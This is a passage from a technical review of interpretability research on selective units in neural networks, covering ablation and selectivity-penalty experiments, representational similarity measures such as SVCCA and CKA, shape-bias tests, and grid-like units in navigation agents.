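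Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap figures are least reliable for the larger networks, because zeroing one weight among millions changes accuracy by hardly more than noise. Their tests on groups of weights showed much larger effects. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

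Chen and colleagues also removed a tenth of the weights at a time and retrained what was left. On CIFAR-10, two ResNets that lost the largest tenth of their weights stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, even after 20 passes through the training data. They recovered after losing any other tenth. When the team removed smaller groups of weights from the largest tenth, the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. The networks could almost fully compensate for losing the rest.

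These results do not refute the pruning rule for whole units, because a sum over hundreds of weights can predict a unit's importance even if the size of each weight is a poor guide to the importance of that one connection. But the results suggest that size alone is a crude measure. Chen and colleagues describe a pruning method that multiplies each weight's size by the activations passing through it, which accounts for both the connection's strength and how much the network uses it.

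## Does a network need selective units in order to learn?

Deleting units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed selective units in order to learn. If deleting a cat unit lowers accuracy on cats, the trained network relied on that unit. But training adjusted all the other weights while the unit was present, and a network that never had a cat unit might have learned to recognise cats equally well another way. Deletion also removes everything the unit does, not only its preference for cats.

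Leavitt and Morcos, by then both at Facebook AI Research, argued that this limits all ablation experiments, including Morcos's own 2018 study. They instead changed how selective the units became during training and then compared the trained networks.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

Training adjusts weights to reduce the loss, so researchers can discourage a property by adding a measure of it to the loss. Leavitt and Morcos used

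loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity).

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, −ln p averaged over the images. Mean selectivity is the average selectivity index, calculated as in the 2018 study, and the experimenter chooses α. If α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect, and setting α to zero gives ordinary training.

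Suppose the cross-entropy is 1.20 and the mean selectivity is 0.35. With α = −1, the loss is 1.55. Lowering the mean selectivity to 0.22 would take 0.13 off the loss, so the total still falls if the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. With α = +1, the loss is 0.85, and the same change in selectivity would add 0.13 to it.

The team averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers:

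mean selectivity = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Uₗ) Σᵤ SIᵤ,

where L is the number of layers, Uₗ is the number of units in layer l, and SIᵤ is the index of unit u. This keeps large late layers from dominating. If a layer of 64 units averages 0.1 and a layer of 512 averages 0.5, the formula gives 0.30, while a plain average over all the units would give 0.46. The formula leaves out the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective because each stands for one class.

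### Training with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet and a version of VGG16, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy, in percentage points |
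|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times (from 0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 3 times (from 0.35 to 0.12) | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 5 times | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 10 times | about −1 |

The networks could therefore do without most of their class selectivity. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy. Reducing it with α = −1 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and accuracy dropped below its original level only when mean selectivity fell to about 0.10 or lower.

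Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Reducing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by at most half a point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

The gain on Tiny ImageNet is less secure than the finding that networks can do without most class selectivity. A 50-layer ResNet also improved on Tiny ImageNet, but neither network trained on CIFAR-10 did. Leavitt and Morcos also tried a related measure of how well a unit separates its preferred class from the rest,

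d′ = (μ_max − μ_−max) / √[(σ²_max + σ²_−max)/2],

where the σ² terms are the variances of the unit's activations for the preferred class and for all the others. Training ResNet18 to have a lower d′ did not improve its accuracy. Raising d′ did much more harm than lowering it, as with the selectivity index.

### Did selectivity move into combinations of units?

A network whose units score low on the selectivity index could still contain selective directions. Suppose one unit's average activation is 4 for cats, 4 for dogs and 0 for trucks, and another's is 8, 0 and 4. Their indices are 0.33 and 0.6. But their activations add up to 12 for cats and 4 for each of the other classes, so a unit in the next layer could subtract 4 from the sum and detect cats perfectly.

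A network can also lower the index more simply, by adding a constant to a unit's activations. Unit 7 in the small classifier described earlier averages 4.0 for cats and 0.15 for the other classes, which gives an index of 0.93. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers the index to 0.16, but the unit distinguishes cats exactly as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 10.

One of Leavitt and Morcos's two tests for hidden selectivity used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations of the axes and constant offsets. If the penalty had only rotated or shifted the activations, penalised networks would have resembled ordinary ones as closely as they resembled each other. In ResNet18, they resembled ordinary networks less closely than they resembled each other at every penalty strength except the weakest.

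This result shows that the penalty changed how the networks represented images, but not that it reduced their selectivity. The other test measured selectivity directly. If **A** is the table of a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, then multiplying it by a suitable table **W** gives the activations along a new set of directions. The team searched for the **W** that maximises

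selectivity of **AW**, subject to **W**ᵀ**W** = **I**,

where **I** is the identity matrix. The condition keeps the new directions at right angles to one another and equal in length. Before scoring each direction, the team shifted its values so that the lowest was zero, which removes any constant offset.

The highest selectivity found in any combination of units fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity from single units into combinations. But the highest selectivity in a combination was always greater than that of single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with the penalty. Selective directions have to exist near the output, because the output neurons calculate their class scores from weighted sums of the last layer's activations. The experiment therefore shows that networks can do without most class selectivity in single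 hidden units, but not that they can do without class-selective directions.

### Training with more selectivity

Increasing selectivity did much more damage than reducing it. ResNet18 lost accuracy even at the smallest positive value of α tested, 0.1, and fell to about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks trained to be less selective were about six percentage points more accurate than those trained to be more selective.

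Leavitt and Morcos checked whether side effects of the method could explain the harm. In ResNet20, large positive values of α left many units "dead", outputting zero for every image. They switched to units that can also output negative numbers, which eliminated the dead units but did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

At α = 0.7, accuracy had already fallen by five points, but most of ResNet20's units still responded to more than 80% of images. This is evidence against another possibility, that units had become silent for most images, which can raise the index without making a unit a useful detector.

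Almost all the units changed their preferred class at least once during training, so the positive term did not lock them into the class they preferred at the start. Introducing the term gradually over the first five epochs, or passes through the training data, reduced the damage slightly. Some of the damage therefore came from interfering with early training.

Another reason may be that early layers have too few feature maps for each class to have its own. The early layers of a ResNet18 have 64 feature maps each. If every map in such a layer responded to a single class, at least 136 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes would have none. Useful early features, such as edges, are also common to many classes.

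The harm from raising class selectivity may not extend to other kinds of selectivity. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied very small networks in which the researchers knew all the useful features. When each input contained only a few features, the researchers could make neurons respond to single features without hurting performance. They changed the starting values of the constants added to the neurons' inputs, which led training to a different solution. Adding more neurons to each layer also made the neurons more specialised, but required more computation.

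### Corrupted and adversarial images

Networks that do well on ordinary test images may still fail when those images are slightly altered. Later in 2020, the same two researchers used their method to study two kinds of alteration: corruptions, such as blur or noise, which resemble accidental damage, and adversarial changes, which are small pixel adjustments that an attacker calculates to make the network give a wrong answer. Networks with less class selectivity were more robust to corruptions, while those with more selectivity were more robust to adversarial changes.

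To explain the difference, the researchers measured the dimensionality of the networks' activity, roughly the number of directions in which it varies. Dimensionality in the early layers was higher in less selective networks, and adversarial images increased it more than corrupted ones did. The researchers also found that sensitivity to small pixel changes varied more between units and between images in highly selective networks. They concluded that the units of less selective networks take part more consistently, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

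The number of units sensitive to an image's pixels could matter more for attacks than for noise. If a small change to the image can shift each of 100 units by 0.1, and the network adds up their outputs, an attacker can choose a change that shifts them all the same way, for a total of 10. Random noise shifts some up and some down, so if the shifts are independent, the total is typically only about 1. If only ten units are sensitive to the pixels, the attacker can shift the total by at most 1.

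The best level of class selectivity therefore depends partly on what the network has to withstand, so it can't be determined from accuracy on clean images alone.

### Selectivity during training

If networks can do without most of their class selectivity, it is unclear why ordinary training produces it. To investigate this, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, trained ten 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured the selectivity index after each epoch (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Each network has four successive blocks of layers, called modules.

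Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It had already risen after about 2,000 batches of 128 images, a fifth of the way through that epoch. Selectivity then stayed high in the last module, but in the first three it fell rapidly for a few epochs before slowly settling at a lower level.

Ranadive and colleagues then deleted units, most selective first, at different points in training. In the first three modules, these deletions did more damage in the early epochs than later, although the pattern was less clear in the second module. Random deletions did about the same damage throughout.

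Selective units therefore mattered more early in training than later. Even so, in the first three modules, deleting random units did more harm than deleting the most selective ones at every stage, including the surge. In the last module, selective units were more important than other units throughout training. This differs from the 2018 result on CIFAR-10, where selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers.

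The team tested whether learning depended on the surge by applying the Leavitt and Morcos penalty to the first three modules with α = −20. Networks penalized from the start did much worse on both the training images and the separate validation images used to check progress. Delaying the penalty until epoch 5 let networks do almost as well as ordinary ones, and starting it at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 4 also did little harm, so the first epoch seems to matter most.

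The strength of the penalty also mattered. Moderately reducing class selectivity from the start of training (α = −1) made little difference, but stronger penalties impaired learning, with some harm at α = −5 and much more at −10 and −20. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which α = −1 improved ResNet18.

Increasing selectivity in the early epochs did not help either. Networks did worse with α values from 1 to 20, even when the team applied values of 1 and 5 for only one epoch.

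### Are selective units left over from early training?

Ranadive and colleagues proposed that the selective units in a trained network's early and middle layers are left over from the first few epochs of training. They suggest that a network behaves almost linearly at first, so stacking layers adds little. Early layers can then learn crude signs of a class, such as a green background for frogs, and later layers can reuse them. A ResNet's skip connections make this easier by carrying signals past intermediate layers. As training continues, the later layers learn better ways to recognise classes and the early class detectors become less useful, but some remain.

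The last module is an exception. It gives the output layer the information needed to choose a class, so its selective units remain useful and there is no reason for them to fade.

As evidence, the team compared how different modules represented the same images. The first module's representations were very similar to those of the last module and the output layer in the first few epochs, but much less so afterwards. This is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it, because two layers can represent images similarly even if the network isn't linear. The team described the idea of early shortcuts as speculation.

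Their own results for smaller networks are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In ResNets with 18 and 34 layers, selectivity surged only in the last two modules. Yet units in the first two modules ended up with an average selectivity index of about 0.2 to 0.3, roughly the same as in the 50-layer network, and that selectivity cannot be left over from a surge. Still, suppressing selectivity from the start did more harm than suppressing it from epoch 5 in these networks too.

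It is also uncertain whether a network needs the early surge in selectivity. When the penalty stayed on from the start, the network had still not caught up after 60 epochs. But when the team removed the penalty after four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20, so missing the early surge did no permanent damage to accuracy. Selectivity may have surged later, once the penalty was gone, or the network may have learned without a surge.

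A strong penalty could also disrupt a new network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At a mean selectivity of 0.4, a penalty with α = −20 adds 8, so reducing selectivity could take priority over learning to classify. Increasing selectivity early in training was also harmful, which may be another sign of general disruption. With either change, the networks predicted a few classes too often during the first epochs. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether the harm comes from changing selectivity or from general disruption.

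Ranadive and colleagues say they do not know how early selectivity helps learning, but they suggest it may be connected to other events at the start of training. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several, including the appearance of small subnetworks that can learn on their own and a "critical period". In earlier research on critical periods, disturbances at the start of training permanently reduced a network's performance. The recovery by epoch 20 suggests a brief loss of selectivity is a milder disturbance.

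### Related tests in other architectures

All these experiments used convolutional networks that classify images. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, tried a similar intervention on other kinds of network. They wanted to suppress monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, such as French text. Their score for a neuron's response to a particular input is

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²,

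where z is the neuron's activation, z̄ is its average over previous inputs, and S² is its variance. If a neuron averages 1 with a variance of 4, an activation of 7 scores 9. The score needs no labelled classes, so researchers can calculate it cheaply during training. However, it measures only how unusual an activation is. A neuron that responds strongly to several rare and unrelated things would also score highly.

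In the standard version of the method, Wang and colleagues took the neuron with the highest score in each batch and replaced its activation with its average, so that later layers had to rely on other neurons. Because training could then make the neuron even more active, they also reversed the direction of the adjustment. For example, suppose a neuron's output z averages 1 but is 7 for a cat. The next layer receives −z + 8, with the 8 held fixed, which equals 1. If a value of 2 would reduce the loss, training has to lower z from 7 to 6 to produce it.

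The improvements were small. The average score of the language model BERT on a set of standard tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after the team tuned the method's settings. Without tuning, the ImageNet accuracy of three sizes of Swin Transformer rose by 0 to 0.2 percentage points. The average error of a network that forecasts rainfall from radar images fell by 0.02%, or by about 0.5% with tuning.

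Having fewer monosemantic neurons probably does not explain all these gains. Simple replacement improved the middle-sized Swin Transformer's accuracy by 0.2 points, the same as the reversed method, but in a separate test on the largest Swin Transformer, it slightly increased the monosemanticity score. Part of the benefit may come from disturbing unusually active neurons during training, much as dropout does.

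Timing also mattered in the rainfall network. Using the method during the main phase of training reduced a second error measure by 1.29%, compared with 0.01% when the team used it only in a short final phase. Early suppression therefore helped this network, whereas strong early suppression of class selectivity had harmed the ResNets, though the tasks and measures of selectivity differed.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applied the same approach to Pythia, a family of language models. Suppressing monosemantic neurons worked best in the middle layers. Larger models had lower monosemanticity scores even before suppression, but they also have more neurons to spread computation across, so their lower scores don't show that monosemantic neurons limit small models.

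Selectivity for simpler features can develop differently from class selectivity during training. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, found that many units in vision transformers preferred edges at particular angles early in training. The early and middle layers then gained more of these units, while the deeper layers lost them. In the 50-layer ResNets, by contrast, class selectivity faded in the early and middle layers and lasted in the deepest ones.

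## How can two networks be compared when their units do not match?

If two networks learn the same task from different random starting weights, unit 7 in one generally doesn't correspond to unit 7 in the other, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves a network's answers unchanged. Reordering the units doesn't usually solve the problem, because one network may use several units to represent what another represents with one. Some units recur across networks, but researchers have to compare whole populations of units to find out whether two layers have learned the same thing.

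In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio compared networks whose units do not match by using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. Morcos was at DeepMind, and Raghu and Bengio were at Google Brain, then a separate laboratory.

### Matching directions instead of units

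Canonical correlation analysis starts from the activations of both networks on the same images. Let **A** be the table for a layer of the first network, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let **B** be the same table for the second network. A list of weights **w** combines the columns of **A** into one column, **Aw**, which gives the activation along one direction. The method finds the weights **w** and **v** that maximise

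ρ₁ = corr(**Aw**, **Bv**).

It then finds the next most correlated pair of directions, using only directions uncorrelated with those already chosen, and continues until the smaller layer has none left. The average of the correlations is a similarity score from 0 to 1.

Suppose each layer has two units, and the second network is a rotated copy of the first:

| Photograph | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
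|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 1 | −7 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| 4 | −5 | −5 | −7 | −1 |

Unit 1 in A has a correlation of 0.8 with unit 1 in B, and the second units have the same correlation with each other. Comparing individual units would therefore suggest that the networks are similar but not identical. But combinations of B's units reproduce A's units exactly. Subtracting 0.6 times B's second unit from 0.8 times its first gives 5, 5, −5, −5, which is A's first unit, and adding 0.6 times the first to 0.8 times the second gives A's second unit. The correlation between each combination and the matching unit in A is 1, and the score is also 1.

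The score would still be 1 if B's activations were also stretched along some directions. This is deliberate, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and could undo any such change.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the technique for comparing deep networks. It added a first step that keeps only the directions of greatest variance in each layer, enough to account for 99% of the total. Without this step, if a layer of 50 directions matches 50 of the 200 directions in another layer, the correlations are the same whether the other 150 directions are noise or useful information.

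Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions two networks share are important. In a CIFAR-10 network, they restricted a layer of 512 units to its top 25 shared directions, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. Matching that accuracy with single units took far more than 25, whether they chose units at random or by how active they were. Even 100 units chosen for their contribution to the top 20 directions did worse than those 20 directions. Each direction was therefore spread over several units, which is further evidence that single units are not always the right things to study.

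Comparing each layer with its own final state showed that layers near the input settled first. Raghu and colleagues used this finding to develop the layer-freezing training method mentioned earlier, which needs less computation. They reported that the method also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

### Separating signal from noise

SVCCA gives every remaining pair of directions equal weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio found that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They selected the 100 directions that had changed least between an early point and the middle of training, and the 100 that had changed most. The first group stayed stable afterwards, while the second kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network did not need,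 but they inferred this from the timing and did not test it by removing those directions.

Their remedy was to weight each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. If **h**ᵢ is the activation along direction i for every image, and **z**ⱼ is the same list for unit j, then the weight αᵢ is proportional to

Σⱼ |⟨**h**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ⟩|,

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The weights add up to 1, and the distance between the layers is

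d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ.

Suppose one direction has a correlation and a weight of 0.9, and another has a correlation and a weight of 0.1. The weighted similarity is 0.82, whereas the plain average is 0.5. The weights come from only one layer, so the distance can change if the layers swap places.

In a test on artificial data, the team hid a shared signal among noise in layers of 200 units. As the share of noise grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated the similarity, SVCCA did somewhat better, and the weighted version's estimate barely changed. However, the noise in this test was weaker than the signal, which is the situation the weighting is designed for.

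### Which networks learn similar solutions?

The team first compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise, which the ablation study had found more fragile. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with one shared set of shuffled labels. All ten reached a training loss near zero.

Early layers were about as similar among the generalising networks as among the memorising ones, perhaps because any network needs edge detectors. In later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks differed from each other as much as either did from a generalising network, even though they had learned identical labels. The generalising networks still differed a lot in their later layers, so they had not all found the same solution. Simpler measures that compare activations unit by unit did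 not reveal the difference between the groups.

In the second experiment, the team varied width by training groups of five networks with between a quarter and seven times the usual number of feature maps in each layer. The average distance within a group fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to 0.28 for the widest. To keep the comparison fair, they always used 128 feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In untrained networks of the same sizes, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training.

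Networks in the more similar groups were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio suggested that the distance might predict accuracy without a test set. But only width varied, and it could affect both distance and accuracy, one of the problems Jiang and colleagues later warned about. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared networks that differed only in their random seeds. For an 18-layer ResNet, the weighted score had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how much two networks differed in accuracy.

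The third experiment reused the 200 CIFAR-10 networks from the ablation study, which had formed clusters according to their robustness to deletion. Grouping the networks by the distances between their eighth layers gave five clusters, which matched the earlier ones almost perfectly. The clusters also corresponded to the learning rate used in training. Two very different methods therefore detected the same differences, but the learning rate may explain both results.

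Finally, the team studied recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text. The layers nearest the input again settled first during training. In a deeper network, the plain average gave noticeably different results from the weighted average.

A recurrent network's internal state also changes as it reads, updating after each word. The team compared the state at each of 20 steps with the state at the last step. In an artificial network that only rotated its state, canonical correlation gave a perfect match at every step, while the simpler measures did not. In the real language networks, canonical correlation showed little similarity until late in the sequence, so the networks were doing more than rotating or stretching their states. When the team fed in the same word repeatedly, the states stayed similar if the repetition began near the start of the text but not if it began after many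 different words, so the effect of a word depended on what the network had already read.

### Comparing images instead of units

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that canonical correlation ignores too many differences between networks. When a layer has as many independent units as there are images, weighted sums of its units can produce any list of activations, so the method finds a perfect match even between unrelated networks. Weighting the correlations doesn't help, because they are all 1. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are training images. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio reduced this problem by averaging each feature map into a single number.

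The other objection is that canonical correlation treats a direction with tiny variations in activity like one with large variations. But training is sensitive to scale, and networks with different starting weights tend to develop similar high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues therefore wanted a score that stays the same when activity is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others.

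Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first compares the images within each network. For every pair of images, it multiplies the two activations of each unit and adds up the products. In the example above, photographs 1 and 4 give 5 × (−5) + 5 × (−5) = −50 in A and 7 × (−7) + 1 × (−1) = −50 in B. All the other pairs agree too, so the score is 1. An equivalent formula for the usual version is

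CKA = ‖**B**ᵀ**A**‖² / (‖**A**ᵀ**A**‖ ‖**B**ᵀ**B**‖),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. If B were instead a copy of A with its second unit's activations tripled, canonical correlation would still give 1, but CKA would give 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the weighted method and 9.9% or 15.1% for two versions of SVCCA, all close to chance. On transformers, all the measures did better than chance, so CKA's advantage did not extend to every architecture.

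CKA also confirmed that wider networks learn more similar representations. The criticism therefore applies to the measure more than to this finding.

### What can a similarity score show?

CKA soon became the standard measure, but researchers found problems with it too. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving the activations for a single image far enough can bring the score between two otherwise identical layers close to zero. If the move is along a direction that the next layer ignores, the network's answers don't change. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating units can also lower the score towards zero. In the two-unit example, replacing the second unit with nine copies has the same effect on CKA as tripling its activations.

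Scores can also be too high. For two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with d units and n images, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 units and 1,000 images, noise scores about 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks can therefore seem more alike than they are. Deeper networks can too, when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the order of the images for one network many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

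Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the claim that image and language networks become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they instead measured whether two networks give an image the same nearest neighbours, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

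According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), two networks can rank all distances between images in the same order and still get a lower CKA score because one network stretches long distances more than short ones. A weak CKA trend therefore doesn't prove that networks agree only about close neighbours.

Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 measures on six tests, and no measure did best on all of them. One test was to separate networks trained on true labels from networks trained on randomised ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SVCCA and CKA both scored 1.00 for an 18-layer ResNet, and the weighted method scored 0.81. For the language model BERT, SVCCA scored 0.64, CKA 0.59 and the weighted method 0.27. The distinction that Morcos, Raghu and Bengio found in image networks is therefore harder to detect in BERT, at least with these measures.

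A more basic difficulty is that the most active directions are not always the most important ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. It learned both perfectly, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the complex one for about 5%. Under representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA, this network looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple property and very different from networks trained only on the complex one. The networks trained only on the complex property did not look particularly similar even to each other, partly because a network can compute a complex property in several ways that no rotation or stretching will match up. Weighting directions by their activity,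 as the 2018 method does, could hide the complex property in the same way.

High scores are still informative. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two networks with scores near 1 on its similarity measure almost always performed a task about equally well. But networks with low scores often did too, so a low score doesn't show that two networks behave differently.

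A high similarity score doesn't show that two networks have similar units. Measures that ignore rotation can't distinguish a network with one cat unit from a network that spreads the same information over ten units. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that ignoring rotation makes no sense when the individual axes have a meaning. Researchers who study selective units want to know whether those axes, which correspond to single units, have a meaning.

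Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They added a term to the loss that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike, which led many units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The average CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between pairs of ordinary networks. Yet the two kinds of network differed in how sharply their units were tuned and how the units were connected. They also behaved somewhat differently on heavily blurred digits, where the specialised networks were right 28% of the time and the ordinary ones 32%.

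## What did behavioural tests and recordings from agents show?

Two networks with the same accuracy can treat unfamiliar images differently, and a behavioural test can reveal the difference without measuring individual units. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and two colleagues, all at DeepMind, borrowed such a test from research on how children learn words.

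### Shape or colour?

The test grew out of a puzzle posed by the philosopher W.V.O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and the linguist can't tell which from one example. Children face the same problem with every new word, and psychologists proposed that certain preferences help them rule out most of the possible meanings. One of these is shape bias, the tendency to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. Landau and colleagues reported this tendency in people in 1988.

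Ritter and colleagues tested Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three photographs. In one trial, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the colour match was a silver capo, a clamp for guitar strings. Each match was the only example of a new word, and the system had to give one of the two words to the probe.

To make the choice, the team used the list of activations **h** that feeds Inception's output layer. The probe received the word of whichever example was closer, so the system chose shape if

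‖**h**(probe) − **h**(shape match)‖ < ‖**h**(probe) − **h**(colour match)‖.

The shape-bias score is the share of probes given the same word as their shape match. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means the shape match was chosen every time.

Inception scored 0.68 (34 of 50 choices) on triples supplied by a child-development laboratory and 0.97 (29 of 30) on triples that the team collected from Google Image Search. The laboratory set contained only ten groups of objects, each shown on five backgrounds, so its trials were not independent and the 0.68 is weaker evidence of a preference than the same score on 50 independent trials would be.

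The team then trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their scores averaged 0.63 on the laboratory images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.96 on the other set, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Ritter and colleagues considered this a large spread for networks with almost identical test accuracy. It is modest in absolute terms, since 0.05 corresponds to two or three of the 50 triples, and the networks generally favoured shape. But test accuracy did not predict which networks had the stronger bias. The correlation was 0.15 on one set and −0.06 on the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

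The preference appeared early in training and then fluctuated. It also carried over to Matching Networks, which add a memory to a trained Inception network so that it can learn from single examples. Across 45 Matching Networks, the preference closely tracked that of the underlying Inception network. An engineer who reuses a trained network may therefore inherit its preference without knowing it, which could matter in a task such as sorting fruit by colour.

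The test compared shape with colour, so it could not show whether networks favour shape over texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in work published in 2019, using images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Standard ImageNet networks usually classified these images by texture, while people nearly always went by shape. Training on images with randomised textures made the networks rely more on shape. The two findings are compatible, because a network can favour shape over colour and texture over shape.

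Ritter and colleagues cautioned that behavioural tests often give no insight into mechanisms, and suggested ablation as a next step. Their score depends on distances calculated from the whole list of activations, so a network could score 0.97 whether it had a few units that responded to shape alone or none.

### Units that resemble grid cells

DeepMind's work on navigation produced units that looked much more like the selective cells known from neuroscience. Grid cells, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal is at one of many spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, typically fire at one or a few seemingly random spots. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells support path integration, in which an animal tracks its position from its own movements. Grid cells may also help an animal find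 a direct route to a remembered place.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do path integration from the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent layer combined these signals over time and passed them through a layer of 512 units to the output. They trained the network to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells, all calculated from the rat's true position. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training.

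To decide whether a unit was grid-like, Banino and colleagues mapped its average activity across the arena and compared the map with shifted copies of itself. For a triangular lattice, this comparison gives a central peak surrounded by a ring of six others. Rotating the ring by 60 degrees leaves it looking the same, but rotating it by 30 degrees doesn't. If r₆₀ is the correlation between the ring and a copy rotated by 60 degrees, and so on, then

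gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀).

A unit scores 0.5 if its correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 at the other angles. The team calculated the score for rings of several sizes and kept the highest.

They also needed a threshold, because a random map can score well by luck. They scattered each unit's patches of activity at random 100 times and found the score that only 5% of the scattered maps exceeded. This threshold averaged 0.37 across units. Of the 512 units, 129 (25%) passed, compared with about 26 expected by chance. Smaller groups resembled other entorhinal cells, such as those that fire along walls. Across 100 training runs, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. Without dropout or a similar form of regularisation, no grid-like units emerged.

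### Silencing the grid-like units

The team then built the network into an agent that had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena. Each time it reached the goal, it earned ten points and restarted from a random place. The agent stored the activity of the grid network's units at the goal (the "goal code") and used it to find its way back. It averaged 289 points per episode, compared with 238 for an agent that used simulated place cells instead. When Banino and colleagues replaced the goal code with one recorded elsewhere in the arena, the agent went straight to that spot and circled it, which showed that the units' combined activity guided its navigation.

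To find out whether the grid-like units contributed more than others, the team silenced 64 of the 256 units in the goal code:

| Units silenced | Average score over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| The 64 most grid-like | 126.1 |
| 64 at random, sparing those strongly tuned to head direction | 152.5 |
| 64 with several patches of activity but low gridness | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score by about 17%, or between two and three visits to the goal per episode. It also made the distance to the goal harder to read from the part of the network that chose the movements. Selective units mattered more than others here, unlike in the image-classifier ablations. Banino and colleagues also used a different method, silencing a whole group of units and measuring the ability those units were supposed to support.

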